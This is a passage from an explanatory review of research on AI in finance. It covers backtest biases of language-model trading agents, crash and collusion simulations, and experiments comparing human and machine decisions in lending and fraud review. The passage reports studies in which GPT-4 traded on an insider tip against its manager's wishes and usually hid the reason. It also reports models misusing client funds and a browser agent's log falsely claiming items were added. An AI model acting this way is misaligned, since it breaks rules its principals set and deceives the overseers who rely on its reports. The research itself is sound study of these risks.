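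Results also depend on whether the market rises or falls. The fund in the first section, whose shares tended to move 1.3 times as much as the index, would be expected to beat the index by 2.4 percentage points in a year when the index rose 10% and cash earned 2%. If the index fell 10% instead, the fund would be expected to trail it by 3.6 points. A backtest of an aggressive agent over a few months of rising prices is therefore weak evidence of the agent's judgement.

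Trading costs can turn a winning strategy into a losing one, particularly for agents that trade often. If an agent replaces its whole portfolio every week at a cost of 0.1% each time, trading costs come to 5.2% a year. Running the language model also costs money, which Xia and colleagues estimate by multiplying the number of trading days by the decisions per day and the cost per decision. Ten decisions a day at 20 cents each, over 252 trading days, cost $504 a year. That is negligible for a $10 million fund but about 5% of a private investor's $10,000 portfolio.

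Selective reporting may distort results more than any of these. Researchers try different models, instructions, shares and dates, and usually write up the version that worked. Suppose they test 100 independent versions of an agent, none with any skill, for three months. With the same 5-point standard deviation, the best version will on average beat the index by about 12.5 points. Real versions resemble one another, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias grows when an agent revises its own strategy after seeing backtest results, because it can test hundreds of versions overnight. Xia and colleagues recommend limiting the number of revisions and keeping back a final period of data that neither the agent nor its makers use until the end.

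To gauge how common these faults are, Xia and colleagues looked at 80 of the 185 studies in their survey. In each of the 80, a system produced trades and the researchers tested the results. Xia and colleagues recorded which precautions each study reported.

| Reported in the study | Group found by March 2026 | Group found later in 2026 | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test periods in time order | 2 of 19 | 48 of 61 | 50 |
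| Trading costs | 1 of 19 | 46 of 61 | 47 |
| Handling of companies that later failed or left the market | 1 of 19 | 47 of 61 | 48 |
| Timing and pricing of trades | 11 of 19 | 36 of 61 | 47 |

On each of these points, between 30 and 33 of the 80 studies did not clearly report what they had done. The third row concerns survivorship bias. If a backtest includes only companies that still exist, the agent can never buy one that went bankrupt, so almost any strategy looks safer than it was.

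These numbers count only what studies report, and a study may have included trading costs without reporting them. The difference between the two groups doesn't show that research improved in 2026, because Xia and colleagues searched different sources for each group and checked the earlier one more thoroughly. The first row probably understates look-ahead bias, since a study can keep its price data in time order and still use a language model trained on text about the test period. Xia and colleagues also note that few papers report failed instructions, abandoned designs or disappointing live results, so the published record is likely to be too favourable.

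An investment committee that receives an impressive backtest of a language-model agent should therefore ask when the model's training data ended and how many versions the developers tried. Without those answers, the committee can infer very little from the returns about how the agent would perform.

### The limits that published designs leave out

Average returns are also a poor guide to how an agent behaves on a very bad trading day. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading designs and rated each on its ability to foresee a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover afterwards. Of the 60 ratings, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

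Wang and Saxena also inspected the seven designs whose developers had released code. None had code outside the language model that enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once it has fallen by a set amount). Four releases lacked a component described in the paper or documentation. The ratings come mostly from the papers, and a running system may have controls that its paper does not mention. When Wang and Saxena rated the released code by the same criteria, 39 of 63 ratings matched those for the papers, 21 were better and 3 were worse. None of the releases could send an order to a broker, so anyone who wanted to trade with one would have to add that function and could add the limits at the same time.

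Twelve of the 15 papers used models from the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old, so their reported returns are out of date. The missing limits still matter, because switching to a newer model does not add a control that belongs outside the model. Gong and colleagues proposed a separate checker that tests every order against the mandate before the order takes effect, which would fill part of this gap.

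The audit found that agents rely on information that outsiders can falsify, and that attackers may be able to influence their instructions, tools or stored memories. None of the 15 papers described both recording the source of a news item and confirming it with another source. Wang and Saxena also gave a share position to three current models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash). All three sold the whole position after a single false headline.

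People make this mistake too. One of the real hoaxes in the test, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The difference is how many traders make the same mistake at once. Wang and Saxena built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made decisions the way the three models had. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with a false headline. In a separate test with no false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits set outside the model removed both effects.

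The size of these crashes depends on the simulation's setup, in which every agent sold its entire position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Agents with different owners, mandates and timetables would spread out their selling. But other research gives some reason to expect agents to behave alike. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction market study in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, and a study by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models acted more alike. A manager who supervises one agent cannot see how many others are about to sell and may have only minutes to intervene, so a limit set in advance is more useful against this kind of failure than a person watching.

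### Collusion without an agreement

Agents can also damage a market by learning to cooperate. Traders with private information make more money if they limit their buying, because heavy buying raises the price and reveals the information.

Suppose a share trades at £100 and two funds both know that it is worth £106. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by £1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each does best to buy 2,000 shares. The price rises to £104 and each fund makes £4,000. If each buys only 1,500, the price stops at £103 and each makes £4,500. But either fund could then cheat by buying 2,250 shares while the other buys 1,500, which would earn it about £5,060. Restraint lasts only if cheating has consequences, for example if the other fund responds by buying heavily in the following rounds. Each of those rounds costs the cheat £500 compared with continued restraint,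 so two are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether learning algorithms could sustain collusion without the kind of understanding human traders would normally need. They simulated a market in which informed traders used reinforcement learning, a method that tries out actions and gradually favours those that have earned the most. Although the algorithms did not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

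Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways in which this happens. In markets where prices are not too noisy, the algorithms learn something like the punishment just described. They respond to an unusual price movement, which suggests that another trader has stopped cooperating, by trading aggressively for a time. In noisier markets, they end up cooperating because of a flaw in how they learn. A large order sometimes loses money through bad luck, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops trying it, and never learns that it was a good choice on average. If all the traders learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, which benefits them as a group.

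Other investors lose in both cases. In the example, restraint means the price reflects only half of the £6 gap instead of two-thirds. A manager who checked her own fund's agent would find healthy profits and no message to a competitor. She would have done well by the usual measure of managerial performance, and no amount of reviewing individual trades would show her the problem, which is visible only across the whole market.

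The algorithms in this simulation were much simpler than language-model agents, and they trained for very many rounds in a market with fixed rules. Real markets change, and new traders arrive to exploit others' restraint. Xia and colleagues treat tacit collusion among trading agents as a plausible risk and say that research on the market impact of large numbers of agents is still lacking. That seems right for language-model agents. For learning algorithms in general, the simulations show that collusion can arise without intent or communication, but not how often it happens on a real exchange.

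### Inside information and client money

Two experiments on older language models tested whether an agent would break the rules for its firm's benefit. In Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn's *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), GPT-4 managed shares for a fictional company that badly needed better results. After being told that its manager disapproved of insider trading, it received a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs, and when it did, it usually hid the real reason from its manager.

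*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models acting as the chief executive of a financial firm would use customers' money to repay the firm's debts. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after misusing customer deposits. The models varied widely in their willingness to misuse the money. Much as economists would expect of people, they also responded to circumstances such as the profit on offer, how risk-averse the prompt told them to be, and how strictly the industry was regulated.

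Neither experiment gives a usable estimate of misconduct in 2026. Developers have since replaced the models, and the researchers wrote the scenarios to create temptation, so even the same models would have different rates of misconduct in ordinary work. Perfect behavior by a newer model in these scenarios would not show how it behaves in ordinary work either, because both experiments are now public and may be in its training data. Backtests of returns have the same problem of look-ahead bias.

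The experiments are more useful for deciding which controls to rely on. In the insider-trading test, the manager's disapproval was only text that the model weighed along with everything else, including the pressure to make money. A separate program can enforce some rules much more firmly. For example, it can refuse any transfer out of client accounts that lacks a second signature, whatever the agent argues. Rules against using inside information are harder to enforce this way. A firm can block trades in companies on a restricted list, but the list only helps if somebody at the firm already knows the information exists. If a tip reaches the agent first, the order looks like any other purchase, and a person would have to read what the agent had read to see what was wrong with it.

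## Experiments that compare human and machine decisions

The backtests compared machines' decisions with those fund managers had made years earlier under different constraints. In an experiment, people and machines decide the same cases, or similar cases that researchers assign at random, so a difference in results is better evidence of how good their decisions are. Some experiments also measure how well people and machines perform together.

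### Advice on twelve investments

In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven language models and 1,201 American adults to advise someone who was thinking of investing. The twelve investments ranged from an index fund to a cryptocurrency robot that claimed to earn 15% a month. In half the conversations the investor wanted an honest assessment, and in the other half he said he was already keen. The investor then replied up to twice more, for example to say that a friend had done well from something similar. Each model went through each version of each case 20 times, for a total of 3,360 conversations, while each person saw a single case.

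| Investment | Suitable advice | People who endorsed it | Model answers that endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk and legitimate | Endorse | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| High-risk but legitimate | Warn of the risk | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent or highly suspicious | Warn and don't endorse | 13–14% | 0% |

These rates are for the first answer. The investor's enthusiasm did not significantly affect people's endorsements, so those who endorsed a fraud were mostly failing to recognise it rather than trying to please the investor.

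The models were also reluctant to recommend anything. They endorsed the sound investments, which included an index fund with a 0.03% fee, less than half the time, though they seldom warned against them. The endorsement rate was low partly because an answer that told the investor to consult a professional before going ahead did not count as an endorsement. The warnings are therefore better evidence that the models could distinguish frauds from sound investments. On a scale from 0 to 5, their warnings averaged about 4.6 for the frauds and close to 0 for the low-risk funds.

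Whether a client is better off with the more cautious adviser depends on how many of the offers she receives are frauds. Suppose she follows the advice, loses $10,000 if she buys into a fraud, and misses $500 of returns if she passes up a sound investment. Leaving aside risky but legitimate offers, she would do better with the models' advice than with the average participant's if more than about one offer in nine were fraudulent, and worse if fewer were. Nearly all the ordinary payments a bank screens are legitimate, so the fraud rate there is far below one in nine.

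The zero may also depend on which model rated the answers. People rated their own answers, while GPT-4o, one of the seven models tested, rated the models' answers. When Powdthavee had a second model re-mark 250 of those answers, it counted 50 endorsements, while GPT-4o had counted 8. Only 22 of the 250 answers concerned low-risk investments, so at least 28 of the 50 endorsements were for risky or fraudulent ones. The sample deliberately included many borderline answers, so it doesn't give a usable error rate. The two models agreed on whether each answer contained a warning.

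The results on pressure have a similar problem. Between 16% and 26% of the people who had first warned against a fraud said they dropped the warning after the investor pushed back, compared with 0–8% for the models. But when GPT-4o judged what people had actually written to the keen investors, the rate for people fell to 4–12%. The models also differed widely. After one push, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Instructing models to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm, as a firm selling investments might well do with its chatbot, weakened the first warnings by 0.44 points but did not remove them.

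Of the participants, 77.5% scored at least four out of five on a test of financial literacy, but they were not fraud analysts or licensed advisers. Four of the six fraudulent cases were plain frauds. One of the two harder cases was a private fund, modelled on Bernard Madoff's, that had returned 12% a year through the 2008 crisis with no losing year. The models only gave advice, and no money moved. Each case was a tidy written description that contained the warning signs, whereas a bank deciding whether to hold a payment usually sees an amount, a device and an account number. The experiment is good evidence that a private investor should ask a language model before sending money to a stranger who promises 40% a year, but it provides little evidence on whether a bank could do without its fraud team.

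### Car loans with and without underwriters

The closest field evidence on professionals making decisions with real money comes from lending. A lender makes thousands of similar decisions and later learns which borrowers repaid, so researchers can judge those decisions much sooner than they could judge a portfolio manager's.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to an automated system that made the decision by itself. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 presentation, about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. Profitability was 26.4% on the human underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) higher on the machine's. The machine's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to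 default, and their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

The underwriters' pay explains some of this gap. Dealers choose between competing lenders, so an underwriter who offers a low interest rate is more likely to win the loan. Indarte (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, a discussion of the paper, notes that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. The lender charged more and required an exception when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. The human underwriters approved a suspicious number of risky borrowers just below that threshold, at low rates. For those loans, the machine's lead in profitability grew to 7.5 points, and the default rate on its loans after three years was 8 points lower. A different pay scheme might have closed part of the gap without automation.

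The machine's lead also grew with the complexity of the loan, which Jansen and colleagues measured by how hard it was to predict default. The machine and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. This is a problem for the common plan of automating easy cases and leaving difficult ones to people, because people did worst on the difficult ones here. Indarte asks whether complex loans were simply easier to manipulate, in which case pay would explain this result too. The lender had also given its underwriters simplified guidelines for weighing factors such as income and credit score, so they may not have been free to use their full judgement.

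### Letting lenders adjust the recommendation

The car lender's experiment had no group in which a person worked with the machine. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested a setup closer to an override. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores the customers of businesses that sell goods on credit. Its neural network recommends how much credit to give each customer. In December 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount to reflect their own knowledge.

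The lenders without the slider were not slaves to the model. Before the experiment, the amount lent already differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, although some firms allowed no departures and others required a manager's approval. The experiment therefore compares more human discretion with less. The slider group's departures from the model grew by 18% more than the control group's, and over the next two months:

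- The share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more.
- Customers' credit scores, from an outside agency, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a scale of 100.
- Orders grew by 68% more, although this figure relies partly on customers' own projections.

The extra discretion improved payments and credit scores mainly for private businesses with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. It made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private businesses that used social media, and it made late payment worse where many lenders competed for the same customer. Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders were knowingly accepting more risk to win sales. If so, their goal differed from the one the model was designed for, and a lower repayment rate doesn't show that they had misjudged their customers.

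Two months is a short time to judge a lending policy. Costello and colleagues chose their subgroups from existing theory but did not register them in advance. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The exact percentages deserve little weight, especially the 68%, but the pattern across borrowers matches what the theory of deferral predicts.

A difference in the model's data may also explain why people helped here but did badly with complex car loans. A complex loan was one whose outcome was hard to predict from the available facts, and a machine can weigh many facts more consistently than a person can. For an opaque business, the model's data lacked facts that the supplier sometimes had. Lenders' notes included remarks such as a customer's assurance that it would pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

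*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for loan officers at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. According to Chen and colleagues' slides, the company used human decisions until 2020, AI decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, and then decisions by loan officers who saw an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning things that are hard to express as a number. A discussant's slides, published by ABFER, a network of finance researchers in Asia, list examples from the officers' written comments, including family support, business prospects and explanations for a lawsuit. The officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's, which resembles the finding on car underwriters. This was not a randomised experiment, so the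 loans on which officers used more soft information may have differed in other ways.

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's advice critically instead of accepting it automatically.

Lending differs from fraud control in ways that limit how far these results transfer. Judging by the car lender's figures, nearly a quarter of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, whereas only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent in the card data that Singh and colleagues used. A machine therefore has far more failures to learn from in lending, and an underwriter sees far more of them. Borrowers also rarely rearrange their finances to get past a lender's model, while criminals change their methods as soon as a bank starts to block them. Finally, a lender can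 spend hours on an application, but a bank handling an instant payment doesn't have that time.

Lending results apply even less to investment. A stock-picker's gains shrink as rivals copy his trades, whereas a borrower's chance of repaying doesn't fall when other lenders notice that he is reliable. Even a large gain in lending therefore gives little idea of what the same technology would earn from investing.

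### Share analysts against a model

The best comparison from investment uses historical data. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a model to forecast share prices twelve months ahead and compared its forecasts with the target prices that professional analysts had published. The model combined several machine-learning methods and used company reports, industry figures and economic data, but not the analysts' forecasts.

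In Cao and colleagues' 2022 draft, the model came closer to the eventual price than the analyst did in 55.9% of forecasts from 2001 to 2018. That lead is small but could be worth a lot. In the draft's backtest, buying the shares on which the model was more optimistic than the analysts, and betting against the others, earned an excess return of 0.75–1.14% a month. However, Cao and colleagues kept improving the model until they were confident that it beat the analysts, because they wanted to study a strong machine rather than run a fair contest. The 55.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a fund would have achieved with the first model it built.

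Much of the analysts' disadvantage came from predictable bias caused by their incentives or psychology. When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to estimate and remove the bias in each forecast, the corrected analysts beat the model 48.2% of the time, which closed about 69% of the gap. A research department could therefore improve its forecasts considerably by correcting them for bias, without replacing its analysts.

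The analysts were more likely to win on:

- small companies whose shares trade rarely
- companies whose value lies in intangible assets, such as brands or research
- companies at risk of financial distress, or in industries where competition was changing quickly

The model was more likely to beat the analysts where there was a lot of public information to read. Costello and colleagues found roughly the same division among borrowers. Language models can now read material that earlier software could not, so the analysts' advantage has probably shrunk since 2018, but nobody can tell from this study by how much.

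Cao and colleagues then gave the analysts' forecasts to the model as an extra input. The combined model beat the original one in 55.8% of forecasts. It also avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the original model's, and made few new ones. Avoiding extreme errors may matter more to a fund than improving average accuracy, because one ruinous position can lose more than many small improvements earn.

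In this combination, the model produced the final forecast, having learned from past results how much weight to give the analysts' forecasts. No analyst reviewed the model's forecast and decided whether to overrule it, so the result supports keeping analysts but doesn't show that they should be able to overrule the model.

After services began to sell data such as satellite images of shops' car parks, analysts who covered the affected companies also improved relative to the model, mainly at brokerages that had hired AI specialists. The model relied on public information, so their improvement may have come from the new data as much as from any skill in working with machines.

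### When a combination beats the better of the two

Such gains are unusual in studies outside finance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23), according to Martech Zone, a marketing site. The site wrongly says that combinations did worse than either people or AI alone.

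A new tool can improve people's decisions even if it would make better decisions alone. Suppose that fraud analysts decide 80% of held payments correctly, a model decides 85% correctly, and analysts using the model decide 83% correctly. The head of fraud operations can truthfully report that the tool has improved her team's decisions, but the model alone would have done better. If the analysts and the model made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 97% of the payments, so combining them could improve decisions considerably. That would require knowing which of them to believe in each case.

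Combinations of people and AI were more likely to work well where people outperformed the AI on its own, MIT Sloan reports. Where the AI was better, giving people the final decision made the results worse, according to *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024). One example is fake-review detection, where AI alone was 73% accurate. People who are worse at a task are often also worse at recognising the machine's mistakes.

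Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations of humans and AI often fell short at making decisions and showed more promise in creative work (MIT Sloan, 2024). Approving a trade or blocking a payment is a decision, while drafting a research note or describing a suspicious transaction is closer to creative work. The same agent might therefore improve a manager's reports but not her decisions about trades and payments.

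All these experiments predate today's models. If the pattern holds, human final decisions will do harm on more tasks as models improve. But a particular bank can't tell from an average over many kinds of task whether such decisions would help or harm its results. Analysts' forecasts improved Cao and colleagues' model, even though the model was better than the analysts, because a statistical procedure set the weight given to each. In Costello and colleagues' study, lenders made the final decision, and they improved results only where they probably knew something the model didn't.

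A bank could apply both lessons to the held payment of £2,000. An analyst who rereads the history that produced the score is trying to do the model's task, which she is less able to do than the model. If she phones the customer, she may learn that a man claiming to work for the bank told her to move her savings, which no transaction record contains. The bank could then let the analyst decide, or it could record what she learned and feed it back into the model. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the second option may be better.

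## Experiments on people who check machine decisions

People who check a machine's decisions can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough checking, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when it is good. The imaginary analyst in the theory section was worth £8 a case only if she caught enough frauds. Two experiments have measured how many frauds real analysts catch.

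### Three fraud analysts and a score

Both experiments used real card payments to a large online retailer. A model scored each payment, and the retailer's system automatically approved 82% of them and rejected 3%. Analysts reviewed most of the rest, so they mainly saw payments that the model could not clearly classify as legitimate or fraudulent.

The first experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), gave three professional analysts more information at each stage. They saw only the payment details and the customer's history at first, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score. The explanation, produced by one of three standard methods, was a coloured list of the six facts that had most raised or lowered the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*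 (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same analysts, using payments they had not seen before.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 36% | 60 s | 76.6% | 49% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25% | 45 s | 82.2% | 49% | 51 s |
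| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 s |
| Data, score and meaningless explanation | – | – | – | 81–83% | 30–39% | 56–62 s |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Half of the payments were frauds, so an accuracy of 51% was about as good as random guessing. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

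Amarasinghe and colleagues made the task more like the analysts' real job. They used the true fraud rate for these payments, 15%, and let the analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. They also used more payments and added meaningless explanations, some of which listed facts such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp. This time the score improved accuracy, and the real explanations did no better than the meaningless ones. The explanations slowed the analysts down and made them more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score and 27–36% with a real explanation.

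The unrealistic fraud rate explains only part of the change. With 15% fraud, the analysts' error rates from 2021 would give an accuracy of about 77% without the score and 72% with it, so the score would still look harmful. Analysts may also judge differently when half their cases are frauds, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Chance could also have played a part, because the 2021 comparison used only 200 payments in each group, and a difference that large would appear about one time in twelve even if the score had no effect. The second experiment is the better guide, especially on explanations.

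Even there, accuracy makes the score look more useful than it was, since an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The loss was 9.5% with the data alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score led analysts to reject fewer honest purchases, but they missed just as many frauds, and the researchers assumed that a missed fraud cost almost four times as much as a rejected honest purchase of the same value.

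The time saved is also less impressive than it looks, because analysts who saw the score saved most of it by passing fewer payments to senior colleagues. The share of payments passed on fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and the researchers added ten minutes for each one, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Passing a payment on is the step most likely to produce new information, because senior analysts often contact the customer.

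If the frauds and the honest purchases had the same average value, the analysts did better than no check at all, because approving everything would have lost about 13% of revenue. But neither experiment let the model decide these payments alone, with a single cut-off between approval and rejection, and a bank would need that comparison before removing its analysts. With the second experiment's error rates (51% of frauds missed and 12% of honest payments refused), the analyst in the theory section would be worth £8 only when the probability of fraud was between about 2.8% and 6.5%.

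These results come from three people, who went through the stages in the same order and may have improved with practice. They also told the researchers that in real work they get feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment did not provide.

### Fair and unfair recommendations

An analyst who misses a fraud may have lacked the facts she needed, so the miss doesn't prove that she trusted the machine too much. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested trust more directly by varying whether the machine discriminated. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

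The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do sums for five minutes and to play a lending game. Each player received a small loan, which tripled in value, and could repay as much or as little as they liked. They then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the most. A fair version used age, education, income and an interview score. An unfair version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a somewhat lesser extent, Germans.

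Each professional made twelve choices between pairs of these applicants, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models. The researchers told the professionals whether their model discriminated, and paid them based on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

The professionals picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, whichever model they had. That implies an override rate of about 45%, but someone who never looked at the recommendation would also disagree with it about half the time. Most participants would have earned more by following every recommendation, but those with a model earned no more than those without one.

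The recommendations still had some influence. Professionals who worked without a model tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model they no longer favoured women, and with the unfair one their choices shifted against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices as much with a model as without one. Participants therefore followed the fair model's advice too little and still let through some of the unfair model's discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

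Only half of this evidence comes from finance, and even the bankers were lending about €4 in a game where borrowers did not have to repay. The follow-up interviews may be more useful to a bank. Participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the model. Staff who are told only that they may overrule it have to decide for themselves what justifies doing so.

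### Better advice and less effort

Gaudeul and colleagues varied the fairness of the advice, while *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) varied its accuracy, in a hiring experiment that people often cite as a warning about AI in general. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

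Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, followed its advice more often and made less accurate judgements. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model also investigates less as her subordinate becomes better informed, but in the worked example she is still better off. For the recruiters, the loss of effort seems to have outweighed the better advice.

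The evidence for this finding is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On a simple count of right and wrong decisions, it was in the same direction but not significant, so the 85% AI may have affected how sure recruiters were more than whom they chose. Recruiters with either AI also did better on average than those with none, contrary to the popular account. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), for example, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "no AI at all".

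Experienced recruiters were more willing than novices to depart from the AI's advice, and they accounted for most of the benefit of the AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was always right, they were less accurate than novices because they rejected correct advice more often.

This evidence does not justify buying a worse scoring model. But a bank that upgrades its model should measure how accurate its analysts' decisions are with the new one, because the model's own accuracy may be a poor guide to theirs.

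Checkers may also trust a machine more than they would a colleague. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it. Like the evidence on recruiters, this comes from outside investment and fraud work. Fraud analysts see far more cases than teachers or recruiters do, and criminals are trying to deceive them.

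### Investors who turn down good advice

The evidence from investment is better for the opposite mistake. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a model to advise on the loans, then showed its advice to bankers, who had the final say. The bankers changed the advice significantly without lowering its average quality.

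Customers visiting a branch received money to invest and made a first decision on their own. They then saw one of three kinds of advice, chosen at random: the AI's advice, the advice that the bankers had finished, or the bankers' version with no mention of AI. After seeing the advice, they made a final decision.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially on riskier loans, and they were better off as a result. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that customers responded this way because they felt they could trust the source, not because they believed that a banker and AI together gave better advice.

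This result counts against the claim that AI reduces the need for people. The bankers did not improve the average quality of the advice, so anyone judging by quality alone would have considered them unnecessary. But without them, customers would have ignored more of the good advice. The same trust would presumably lead customers to follow bad advice too, and Yang and colleagues say that a banker's involvement can reduce aversion to algorithms "for better or worse". A bank could abuse this trust by keeping a banker's name on advice that no banker had properly read.

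Professionals also reject good advice. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply chain workers discounted algorithms' recommendations. They also cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. This complicates attempts to reduce automation bias, because a bank that shows its analysts the model's worst errors may teach them to ignore it when it is right.

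### Checking the work of an agent

A fraud score is one number, while an agent researching a company may open dozens of pages and make many small choices before answering. The person who approves the purchase has to find the choice that was wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem with an agent that uses a web browser. It shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. In the first of three studies, each with twelve participants, employees of a large technology firm supervised the agent on three tasks:

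- When they ordered a pizza, one of nine completed attempts was wrong.
- When they collected a set of recipes, five of ten were wrong.
- When they worked out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve were wrong.

In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. An investment agent could make the same kind of mistake by reporting that it had checked a company's debts when it had only opened last year's accounts.

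The researchers then tried other ways to present the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the last study, a new display based on these findings helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. They also became more confident in answers whose errors they had missed, much as explanations had made the fraud analysts more confident without making them better.

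These were small studies of everyday tasks, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes, but there is similar evidence from programming. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for signs of particular faults. The paper also cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

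*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise it while it works. But participants in the first browser study, who could watch the agent live, edit its plan and take over the browser, still let many mistakes through.

Approval fatigue is harder to assess. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. This is plausible, but it comes from a risk-management framework, not new measurements. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters spent less time on the second half of the scored applications, yet their accuracy hardly changed. However, they worked for only about an hour, so the result may not apply to fraud analysts, who review decisions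 all day.

Skills would take even longer to fade. Dell'Acqua cites Beane's (2019) research on robotic surgery as evidence that people can lose skills when they hand too much to a machine. Neither fraud experiment followed its analysts long enough to test this, so the argument that it happens in finance still relies largely on Bainbridge's reasoning about process plants and cockpits.

### What might make people check better

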